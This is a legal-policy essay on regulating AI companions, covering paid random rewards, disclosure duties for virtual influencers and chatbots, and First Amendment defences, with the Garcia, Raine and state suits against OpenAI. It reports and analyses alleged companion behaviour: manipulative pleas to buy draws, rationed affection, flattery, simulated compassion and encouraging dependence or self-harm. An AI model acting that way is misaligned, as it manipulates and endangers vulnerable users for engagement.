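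Scripted romance games already sell random rewards. In *Love and Deepspace*, a Chinese mobile game from 2024, players pay for random "memories", some of which unlock scenes with the fictional men they are courting. Players become attached to these characters even though the dialogue is written in advance. A rule on paid random rewards should therefore cover both scripted games and AI companions, and there is little reason to write a separate one for companions.

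An AI companion could pressure a user to buy more random draws. After she has lost nine draws for a red coat, it might tell her that it has always wanted the coat and ask her to try once more. Consumer law on manipulation addresses this better than gambling law does, because the problem is a false plea aimed at someone who may be attached to the persona. Compliance with a ban on such pleas during paid draws would be easy to check with test accounts.

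### Is unpredictable affection a variable reward?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals kept pressing a lever or pecking a disc most persistently when food came after an unpredictable number of attempts. Slot machines and loot boxes pay out in the same way. A companion that answered four messages coolly and the fifth with a declaration of love would resemble them, and its user might keep writing for the next declaration.

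Unpredictable affection from a companion is a kind of variable reward. *A fair digital future at risk*, by the campaign group EDRi, lists variable rewards and endless scrolling among the addictive designs that pressure people to return. But Article 15 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers rewards that users pay for, and a kind word within a subscription is probably not a virtual item with its own price. The proposal's separate right to switch off features designed to encourage compulsive use fits better, if the operator designed the affection to encourage such use.

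The comparison with gambling is much stronger if the user pays for each message in tokens. Every attempt to win affection then costs money, and the operator profits directly when a cool reply prompts another message. A court would still have to accept affection as a prize, which is unlikely outside Belgium.

Several features of affection do not fit the gambling model. A companion's warmth depends largely on what the user has just said, whereas a slot machine's odds do not depend on how the player treats it. The operator could not publish meaningful odds of the companion saying "I love you", because they would differ between a user describing a funeral and one asking for a recipe. Losing is also hard to define, because a user who gets a cool reply has still received a reply. Unpredictability is also a normal part of how people behave, and a companion that was equally delighted by everything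 would be duller and might be more sycophantic.

There is little evidence that operators deliberately ration affection. The closest finding comes from the farewell experiment by De Freitas and two colleagues, in which the chatbot hinted at something more to come and curiosity helped keep people in the chat. The chatbot hinted only once, so the experiment did not test whether irregular warmth builds a habit over months.

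Gambling law would also not cover rewards that are completely predictable. Ani, a flirtatious companion that xAI launched in 2025, had an affection score that rose as users pleased the character and unlocked more revealing content at higher levels. This involves no chance, so it would not count as gambling, but it gives users a clear reason to keep talking.

A duty to test the effects of engagement optimization would cover a companion trained to withhold warmth to get users to write more, whether it expresses affection at random or on a fixed schedule.

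## Rules for virtual influencers and the duty to disclose an artificial persona

Disclosing a fact costs an operator far less than testing a product for months. Legislators have already written disclosure rules for another kind of artificial character, the virtual influencer, which is a computer-generated persona that promotes products. A studio, agency or brand writes the character, produces the posts and collects the fees.

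*Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) dates the modern format to April 23, 2016, when the Instagram account Miquela published its first post. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou had created the character with computer graphics but gave followers no explanation. Two years later, a staged "hack" of the account revealed that Miquela was a product of Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. In June 2018, *Time* listed the character among the 25 most influential people on the internet. A Calvin Klein advertisement paired Miquela with the model Bella Hadid in 2019.

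A follower in 2017 might not have known that Miquela was artificial, or whether a brand had paid for a particular post. Learning one of these facts does not reveal the other. A fan who knows that Miquela is computer-generated may still mistake a paid mention for the creators' own taste, and labeling a post "ad" does not tell followers that no real person is wearing the advertised jeans.

An influencer's artificiality matters most when a recommendation depends on having a body, whereas payment matters for almost any recommendation. For example, a virtual influencer's claim that a cream cleared its skin must be false because it has no skin.

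### What each rule requires

Most of the rules cover only one of the two facts:

| Rule | Requires disclosure that the persona is artificial | Requires disclosure of payment |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Endorsement Guides | No | Yes |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Yes, in visual advertisements | No |
| Indian advertising guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese labeling measures | Yes, for AI-generated content | No |
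| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Usually | No |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 11 (proposed) | No | Yes |

The Endorsement Guides explain how the FTC applies the ban on deceptive practices to advertising. Endorsers must disclose any connection to a seller that their audience would not expect and that could affect the audience's trust in them. The FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) gives practical advice on how to do this. Since July 2023 the guides have defined an endorser as someone or something that "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". The operator of the virtual influencer Miquela must therefore disclose payment just as a human influencer would.

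The FTC's Endorsement Guides do not require a virtual influencer's operator to announce that the persona is artificial, but they require any personal experience in an endorsement to be genuine. A post in which the persona claims to have used a skin cream could therefore be deceptive even with a clear "ad" label. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned businesses from creating or buying consumer testimonials that misrepresent whether the person giving them exists.

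The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that produces an advertisement for its goods or services to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" it knows the advertisement contains. The term covers a digital figure meant to look like a human performer but not recognizable as any real one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone.

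The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is little to a brand that can afford a popular persona. The agency behind Aitana López, a Spanish virtual influencer, has reported unaudited earnings of up to $11,000 in a month.

The operator of a companion app would have to comply with the law if it advertised the app with a video of an invented girlfriend talking to the camera. The operator might try to use the law's exemption for advertisements that promote video games and similar works, which applies if the performer appears in the same way in the work itself. The law does not apply to users' later private conversations with the companion, because they are not advertisements.

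Since June 2021, the Indian advertising industry's self-regulatory body has required virtual influencers to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a real person, in addition to labeling advertisements. China's measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video, whether or not the content is commercial.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

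Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, older systems had until December 2 to add technical marks to AI-generated content, but that grace period did not cover the duties to inform people. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires businesses that publish deep fakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines deep fakes as content that resembles "existing" persons. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and mentions realistic AI-generated personas. A persona that artists build entirely in 3D software, without AI, would fall outside the definition. Works that are evidently artistic or fictional need only a less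 obtrusive disclosure, but purely commercial content does not qualify.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This covers companions, and also virtual influencers whose software answers followers' messages. The same persona can therefore broadcast to a million people and hold private conversations with some of them.

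The guidelines do not bind courts. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) left formal adoption until all translations were ready.

### Does the Digital Fairness Act cover a persona with no human behind it?

EU law already prohibits hidden advertising, but the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) found that the responsibilities of the businesses in influencer marketing are not always clear. Article 11 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to label every promotional communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Brands would have to ensure, by contract or other means, that their influencers comply. Influencers would be barred from directly urging minors to buy something.

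The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes part of the definition of influencer marketing, which covers traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products "in exchange for payment". Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?* objects that this definition recognizes influencers only as people who sell.

Under EU consumer law a trader is a person or a company, so Miquela cannot be one, but the business that runs her account can. That business could argue that it has no popularity of its own, since followers liked Miquela and few had heard of Brud, the company behind her. A court would probably reject this argument, because otherwise any company could avoid Article 11 by inventing a persona. Treating the persona's popularity as the company's is the more sensible reading, though it is an inference from the definition's wording.

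The payment requirement creates a clearer gap. If a shoe company invents an influencer to promote its own shoes, nobody pays it for the promotion. The general ban on hiding commercial intent would still apply, but Article 11's fixed wording probably would not.

The definition also fits private companions poorly. Suppose a user has a companion called Emma that nobody else talks to. Emma has no audience to be popular with. If a brewer paid for a recommendation in the chat, again only the general rules would apply to the operator. A public character on Character.AI that talks to thousands of people is closer to an influencer.

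### Why a label suits a broadcast

Everyone who sees Miquela's post sees the same picture, and many of them don't know that she is artificial. The operator can inform them all with one label, without knowing anything about any of them. The label is also useful when they see the post, because a viewer who learns that Miquela cannot have used the skin cream she recommends can ignore the recommendation.

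The label still has to be clear enough for people to notice and understand. In a 2016 experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, 242 adults viewed a news page with an article an advertiser had paid for, and fewer than one in ten recognized it as advertising. Labels with the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones. This supports the fixed wording in Article 11, although "commercial collaboration" is the weaker of its two options.

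### A user who already knows

Emma's user chose the companion's name and hair and wrote its backstory. A notice that Emma is an AI tells her nothing new.

Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, raise two objections to relying on such notices. First, the duty may not apply, because Article 50(1) exempts interactions whose artificial nature is obvious, as it almost certainly is to someone who has designed her own companion. Second, people who know they are talking to a program still attribute feelings to it. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a simple chatbot from 1966.

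The European Commission's guidelines largely answer the first objection. They limit the exemption to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Systems open to the general public do not qualify if vulnerable people may find the interaction less obvious. The guidelines exempt computer-controlled characters in a single-player game if every user can tell what they are, but not a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal.

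For most systems, one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough. But the European Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, and gives AI companions as an example because users may become attached to them or dependent on them. Once the first notice has told users that they are interacting with an AI, which they may not have known, later reminders are meant to influence how they feel about that fact.

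Some companion users do not know whether they are talking to an AI. Children and people with dementia or in a mental health crisis may be unsure, and Linky's users may not know which of the characters messaging them are human. The guidelines therefore also expect an AI system to disclose its nature whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. This is probably the most valuable disclosure for companions because it comes when a user needs it. It can interrupt a role-play in which "Are you real?" is part of the story, but a short answer outside the story would disrupt it only slightly.

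### What experiments show

Disclosure can have a large effect on people who would otherwise not know they were dealing with a machine. In a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company received sales calls from either a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although the software was the same.

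A label can also reduce comfort, even when the disclosure rule works as intended. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that people who described a personal situation felt more heard after a reply written by AI than after one written by a human, but felt less heard when told that the reply came from AI.

These results are hard to apply to Emma's user. The customers and the people seeking a sympathetic reply learned something that changed their view of the other party, but Emma's user already knew Emma was artificial when she downloaded the app.

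Knowing that a listener is artificial may encourage people to confide in it. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Frei and Sparzynski also warn that this knowledge can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious users. A reminder meant to make these users more careful might therefore reassure them that nobody is judging them.

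Evidence that reminders cause distress is less direct. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeatedly telling isolated people that their main source of support is not human could make them feel more alone. The argument is plausible, because users who know that a companion is artificial can still grieve for it. But they base it on research into users' experiences rather than a trial of reminders, and they call for more research on how and when to give reminders.

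A useful trial would randomly assign existing companion users to receive either one notice at the start or regular reminders, and follow them for several months.

Frei and Sparzynski suggest limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, instead of using the fixed schedules in some companion statutes. Someone asking for a recipe would not be interrupted. But users would receive the reminders when they are most upset, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning matters most.

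### What users may not know

Frei and Sparzynski favor a North Carolina bill, SB624, that would require AI companions to disclose that they are statistical models designed to imitate conversation and do not experience emotions such as love. This is more informative than "I am an AI", since a user may know that a companion is software and still believe it cares about them. But if the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human thoughts and feelings to software, persists when people know they are talking to a machine, a longer explanation may not weaken it much either.

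Commercial facts are easier to state, and users are less likely to guess them. Emma's user cannot tell from the conversation that a brewer paid for a recommendation, or that the operator trained Emma on whether people came back the next day. Rauh and colleagues found that designs meant to increase spending and engagement are common in popular companion apps.

A general warning about an operator's motives would probably do little. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot after telling them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it. Only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed that, perhaps because the chatbot was pleasant to talk to.

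Disclosure can also make the party with the conflict of interest behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An operator might similarly treat a notice about engagement as permission to pursue engagement harder. The notice should therefore not replace limits on what the operator may do.

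Disclosures are more likely to help when they give specific facts at the right time. The notice "A brewer paid for this suggestion" should appear beside the suggestion. The subscription page should state that the operator trains Emma on return visits and explain how to turn off features that encourage those visits.

EU consumer law may already support the second of these notices, because traders must describe a service's main characteristics before a consumer is bound by a contract. The Commission's guidelines accept that a companion app's use of AI may be one of these characteristics. The case is stronger for disclosing that the companion is trained to encourage return visits and that the operator can change its persona without warning, because a new subscriber already knows that Emma is an AI but cannot learn either of these facts by talking to it.

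## Whether a companion is protected as speech, like other media

A disclosure rule makes an operator publish words that the government has chosen, and a rule against guilt-inducing goodbyes restricts what its companion may say. In the United States, both kinds of rule have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". If companions have the same protection as novels, courts will probably strike down some of these rules, even if they are sensible.

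### Why the law leaves sad novels alone

Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with its lovesick hero shooting himself. Leipzig banned the novel the next year for fear that readers would copy him. The fear had some basis. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, which he called the Werther effect. Even so, few modern governments would consider banning a tragic novel.

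One reason is that a book's emotional force is hard to separate from its message. A regulator who wanted *Werther* to cause less despair would have to rewrite the ending. Most readers are also not harmed, and if officials could decide which feelings are excessive, they could use that power against ideas they dislike.

Courts have not always protected new media as speech at first. In 1915 the US Supreme Court held that showing films was simply a business, and it did not extend First Amendment protection to films until 1952.

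### Violent video games

The leading case on interactive media is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two.

American law allows the government to restrict a few traditional categories of speech because of their content, including obscenity and incitement. The Supreme Court refused to let California add a category for violent material aimed at children, because a legislature may not remove protection from speech by weighing its value against its social costs. Outside the traditional categories, a restriction on content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

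California argued that video games are different because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969. He also listed the player's interaction with the virtual world among the ways in which games communicate ideas. On this reasoning, a medium does not lose its protection as speech because it responds to its user.

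Not everyone in the majority shared Scalia's reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the law too vague to stand, but he suspected that playing a violent game might be very different from reading a book (The New Atlantis, 2011). An AI companion that has talked to one person for two years is less like a book than any game the Court considered, so a later court might find Alito's caution more persuasive than it seemed in 2011.

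The Court was equally demanding about evidence. California's studies did not prove that violent games cause aggression, and the effects they found were small and no different from those of other media. One of the state's experts had found about the same effect from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Because California had not restricted cartoons, the Court doubted that the law's real purpose was to protect children from aggression.

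A legislature that restricted what companions say would face both problems. Much of the evidence that companions foster dependence is correlational, and the largest randomized test of a warmer manner found no detectable effect on emotional health. If the legislature banned declarations of love by AI companions but not by the scripted men of *Love and Deepspace*, operators would compare those characters to the cartoons. The comparison with other objects of attachment can therefore decide whether a rule that burdens speech survives. The legislature's best answer would be evidence that companions affect users in ways that scripted characters do not.

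### Ideas are not products

People have also sued over media after an injury. Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

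Negligence claims have usually failed too. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed her son's suicide on Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players improvise a story together. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed at a Kentucky school sued companies whose games, film and websites the 14-year-old gunman had used. The courts rejected both claims, and in *James* the court held that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting.

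A few media companies have faced liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is closer to AI companions. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver, and California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station.

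A later California court distinguished *Weirum* when it rejected a suit over an Ozzy Osbourne song. The radio station in *Weirum* had urged its listeners to act during a live broadcast, whereas Osbourne had recorded the song years before a young man killed himself after listening to it. A companion's replies are more like the broadcast because they also reach the user in real time.

### Arguments for protecting a companion's output

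Two versions of a hypothetical video game make these arguments easier to test. Both have an innkeeper who tries to stop the player from leaving at night. In the older version, a writer scripted all 400 of her lines. In the newer one, a language model improvises her replies from a one-page description of her history and temperament.

The argument with the best precedent is that users have a right to receive what the companion tells them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to request it from the post office. The right belonged to the readers, so it did not matter whether the foreign publishers had any rights. By the same reasoning, a player has as much right to hear an innkeeper character whose lines a language model improvises as one whose lines a writer scripted, even though the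 model has no rights.

But a right to receive speech includes a right to refuse it. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders decide which mail was sexually provocative and stop it. A user who tells her companion goodnight has refused further conversation in much the same way. The argument from users' rights is therefore weakest against rules that enforce a user's own choice.

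A second argument for protection is that a companion expresses its developers' choices. Developers choose the training material and tone, and often write the persona. The scripted innkeeper's lines clearly express her writer's choices. The improvised innkeeper's lines express them more loosely, as when a director gives actors a scene and lets them improvise the dialogue, but courts would hardly deny protection to improvised theater. On Character.AI, the users who create the characters make many of these choices.

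The result of engagement optimization is harder to call an expressive choice. In the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a California law that restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that their feeds carried a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Their employees had also made choices, such as telling the algorithms to maximize engagement. Davila was not persuaded and called the feeds "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

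If the improvised innkeeper clings to the player because the studio trained her on return visits, the studio would struggle under Davila's reasoning to present the clinging as its artistic judgment. The comparison is limited because a feed arranges other people's posts, while the innkeeper produces new sentences. Davila's ruling was also preliminary, and he decided only that the companies had not yet shown their feeds were expressive.

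Companies also argue that companions continue a long tradition of fiction. In the first major case about a companion, the defendants compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The comparison suits both innkeepers, since a player who hears about wolves on the road knows that she is in a story, but it doesn't suit a companion's advice about real medicines well, because the user may act on it. One conversation can contain both fiction and advice, so a court would do better to classify the exchange that caused the injury than the whole app.

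### Arguments against protection

Critics reply that speech needs a speaker, and nobody intends a language model's particular words. They are right about the improvised innkeeper, though a writer did intend the scripted one's words. But in *Hurley* (1995) the Supreme Court held that expression does not need a single clear message to be protected, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse as examples. If both innkeepers warn that "the wolves are out tonight", the player reads the same sentence. A government free to censor only the improvised version could also decide what chatbots tell people about elections. The free speech group FIRE stresses in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) how much people now rely on AI to find information and communicate.

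The lack of intention matters more to liability, where it makes a companion look more like a machine with a known failure rate than like a book. Paladin faced liability for a manual it had meant criminals to use. But perhaps no one at a companion's operator intended its worst reply, so a court would have to look for fault in what the operator could foresee and whether it took reasonable care.

Plaintiffs prefer to say that they are challenging a product's design. A useful test is whether the complaint would survive if the product's words were different. In both versions of the game, a player could still complain that the inn charges their card after one accidental press, that there are no age checks, or that messages arrive at two in the morning. A complaint that the innkeeper told a suicidal player to go ahead would not survive, because it depends on the words. If the studio had left out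 a standard self-harm filter, a lawyer could call that a design defect, but a jury would still have to read the innkeeper's reply to know that anything had gone wrong.

Private, persistent pressure is also arguably closer to conduct than to publishing. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court rejected a free speech defense and upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her suicidal boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who sought out suicidal people online, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide and kept only the ban on "assisting" it. American courts evidently accept some liability for words that press one vulnerable person, but not a general ban on encouraging suicide.

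The conduct argument does not fit the scripted innkeeper, who gives every player the same lines, but it fits the improvised one much better if she remembers that a player is lonely and uses that loneliness. Carter, however, knew what she was doing, so an operator would be comparable to her only if it knew that its companion put this kind of pressure on users and let it continue.

A court should probably treat most of a companion's output as speech, mainly for the sake of the people who read it. This would not protect everything the operator does, just as a newspaper with full freedom of speech must still obey the rules on canceling subscriptions.

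### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first court to face these arguments avoided most of them. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and had fallen in love with it.

The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The companies argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* recounts. On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the claims go ahead:

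- Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".
- The app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.
- Claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices could continue, and Google could be liable as the maker of a component.
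- The claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, partly because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Conway wanted a better explanation of *how* a chatbot resembles games and films, because a list of similar media did not answer that question. She did not rule that chatbots have no First Amendment protection or find that Character.AI caused the boy's death.

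AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds it absurd to doubt that a string of words is speech, and thinks the real uncertainty is who is speaking. He also considers the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that Roblox had addicted its users and said that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful".

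Goldman is right about the hard cases, such as the missing self-harm filter, but his objection goes too far if it also covers a billing button. He also wrote that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the government may not require them. That argument weakened a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, so it does not settle whether the government may require age checks for companions.

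FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can follow the order but do not have to.

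### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT's emotionally responsive design encouraged his dependence on it. They later added that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards some months before he died. Columbia University reports that, according to the parents, OpenAI instructed the model to make users who brought up self-harm feel heard and to always keep the conversation with them going. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

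No court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment bars the Raines' claims. The alleged instruction never to end the conversation would be a good test. It looks like design because the operator chose it and it applies whatever the topic, but it works only through what the model writes.

Many other private suits against OpenAI in California are now part of one coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a separate federal case in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument that the harm was unforeseeable succeeded in *James*, but the game makers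 in that case could not read what the gunman had typed. OpenAI's defense depends more on what its records showed and whether it should have acted on them.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had filed its own in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety that ChatGPT did not have. They also allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

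The main theory, that OpenAI misled parents, avoids much of the dispute about AI speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a court can judge OpenAI's own statements to parents without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are protected speech. The allegations about flattery and simulated compassion are harder to separate from the replies, and an order to make ChatGPT less sympathetic would raise that question directly.

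### The social media trials

Social media cases have gone further, and they are the main precedent for suing over design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, identified in court as K.G.M., who had used their services since childhood. According to Hollingsworth LLP, her lawyers challenged features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications rather than any particular post. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

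Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to set the verdict aside under the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Kuhl refused in June because she found substantial evidence that the design had caused the harm "regardless of the content", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Both companies gave notice of appeal in July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court could still reverse the jury's verdict on the speech question.

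A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full extent of its apps' harm to mental health. In August a judge ordered the company to take protective measures and pay another $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The verdict concerned what Meta concealed, so it is closer to the states' main theory against OpenAI than to the K.G.M. case.

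A third trial, which four states brought against Meta in Oakland, ended after less than ten days. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with attorneys general across the country on August 26 for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' late-night access and daily use. Keller (2026) writes in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that about $5 billion of the total depends on the states persuading Meta's competitors to make similar commitments. She could find no precedent for this arrangement.

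Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics complain the states won terms from Meta that would have failed constitutional review if a law or court order had imposed them. A company may agree to give up rights that a legislature could not take from it, so the settlement is poor evidence that a statute with the same terms would survive review, whether it covered Instagram or an AI companion.

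Section 230 protects a site from liability for other people's posts. It suits companion operators less well than Meta, because a companion's replies come from the operator's own system. But operators may have a better First Amendment argument than Meta. K.G.M.'s lawyers could describe how autoplay had kept her watching without relying on the content of the posts. A companion's user stays in the app largely because of the conversation, so Kuhl's "regardless of the content" would be much harder to prove.

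### Which companion rules look like content rules

A rule is content-based if an official has to read the message to know whether someone broke it. By that standard, the proposals for companions would probably meet these American tests:

| Rule for companions | Does compliance depend on what the companion says? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cancellation | No | Ordinary consumer law |
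| Off switch for unsolicited messages | No | Moderate scrutiny, if any |
| Testing the effects of engagement optimization | No | Ordinary regulation, unless the operator must publish its views |
| Notice that the companion is AI | The operator must add a fixed text | Lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures |
| Accepting a goodbye | Yes, at one moment | Disputed, but the user's own choice supports it |
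| Ban on flattering minors | Yes, throughout | Probably strict scrutiny |

Courts cannot decide every case by labeling a rule "design" or "content". The court that let California restrict personalized feeds had earlier blocked other parts of the same law, including default limits on notifications to minors at certain hours, even though a time limit looks like a pure design rule. Lawmakers also can't turn a content rule into a design rule by calling it one. New York's new law prohibits certain "features", but these include messages that use flattery or encourage secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An operator will argue that the law therefore restricts topics and tones of speech.

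Some false claims are protected as speech and others are not. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. Fraud is unprotected because the liar is after money or something else of value. A ban on a companion pretending that it will suffer unless the user pays would therefore have a strong legal basis, while a ban on the same plea at bedtime, when no money is involved, would be easier to challenge.

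Even data rules can face a First Amendment challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market to doctors, because it singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same records. A law that barred companion operators from using confidences for advertising, but not for other purposes, could draw the same objection. It would be safer to restrict all uses of intimate records except those the user needs, such as remembering her mother's operation.

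### How European law weighs expression

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as protecting health or the rights of others. European courts therefore apply a form of proportionality where American courts would often apply strict scrutiny, and they give national authorities more room to restrict commercial expression. Whether a companion's output counts as expression would probably affect the outcome much less at the European Court of Human Rights than in a Florida court.

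In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach from *Brown*. It accepted the German city of Bonn's ban on a laser game in which players simulated killing each other, because the ban protected human dignity. The case concerned the freedom to provide services, not speech, but the *Brown* majority would hardly have accepted that a game's offensiveness justified banning it, even for adults.

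European courts do not accept every restriction that is justified as protecting children. In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Lithuania over a book of fairy tales, some of which included same-sex couples. The authorities had suspended its distribution and then required a label warning that it might harm children under 14. The court found that these measures had no legitimate aim. A warning label on an AI companion would need a better reason than official disapproval of users' relationships with it.

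A European product liability case, *Krone* (2021), resembles the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to put grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

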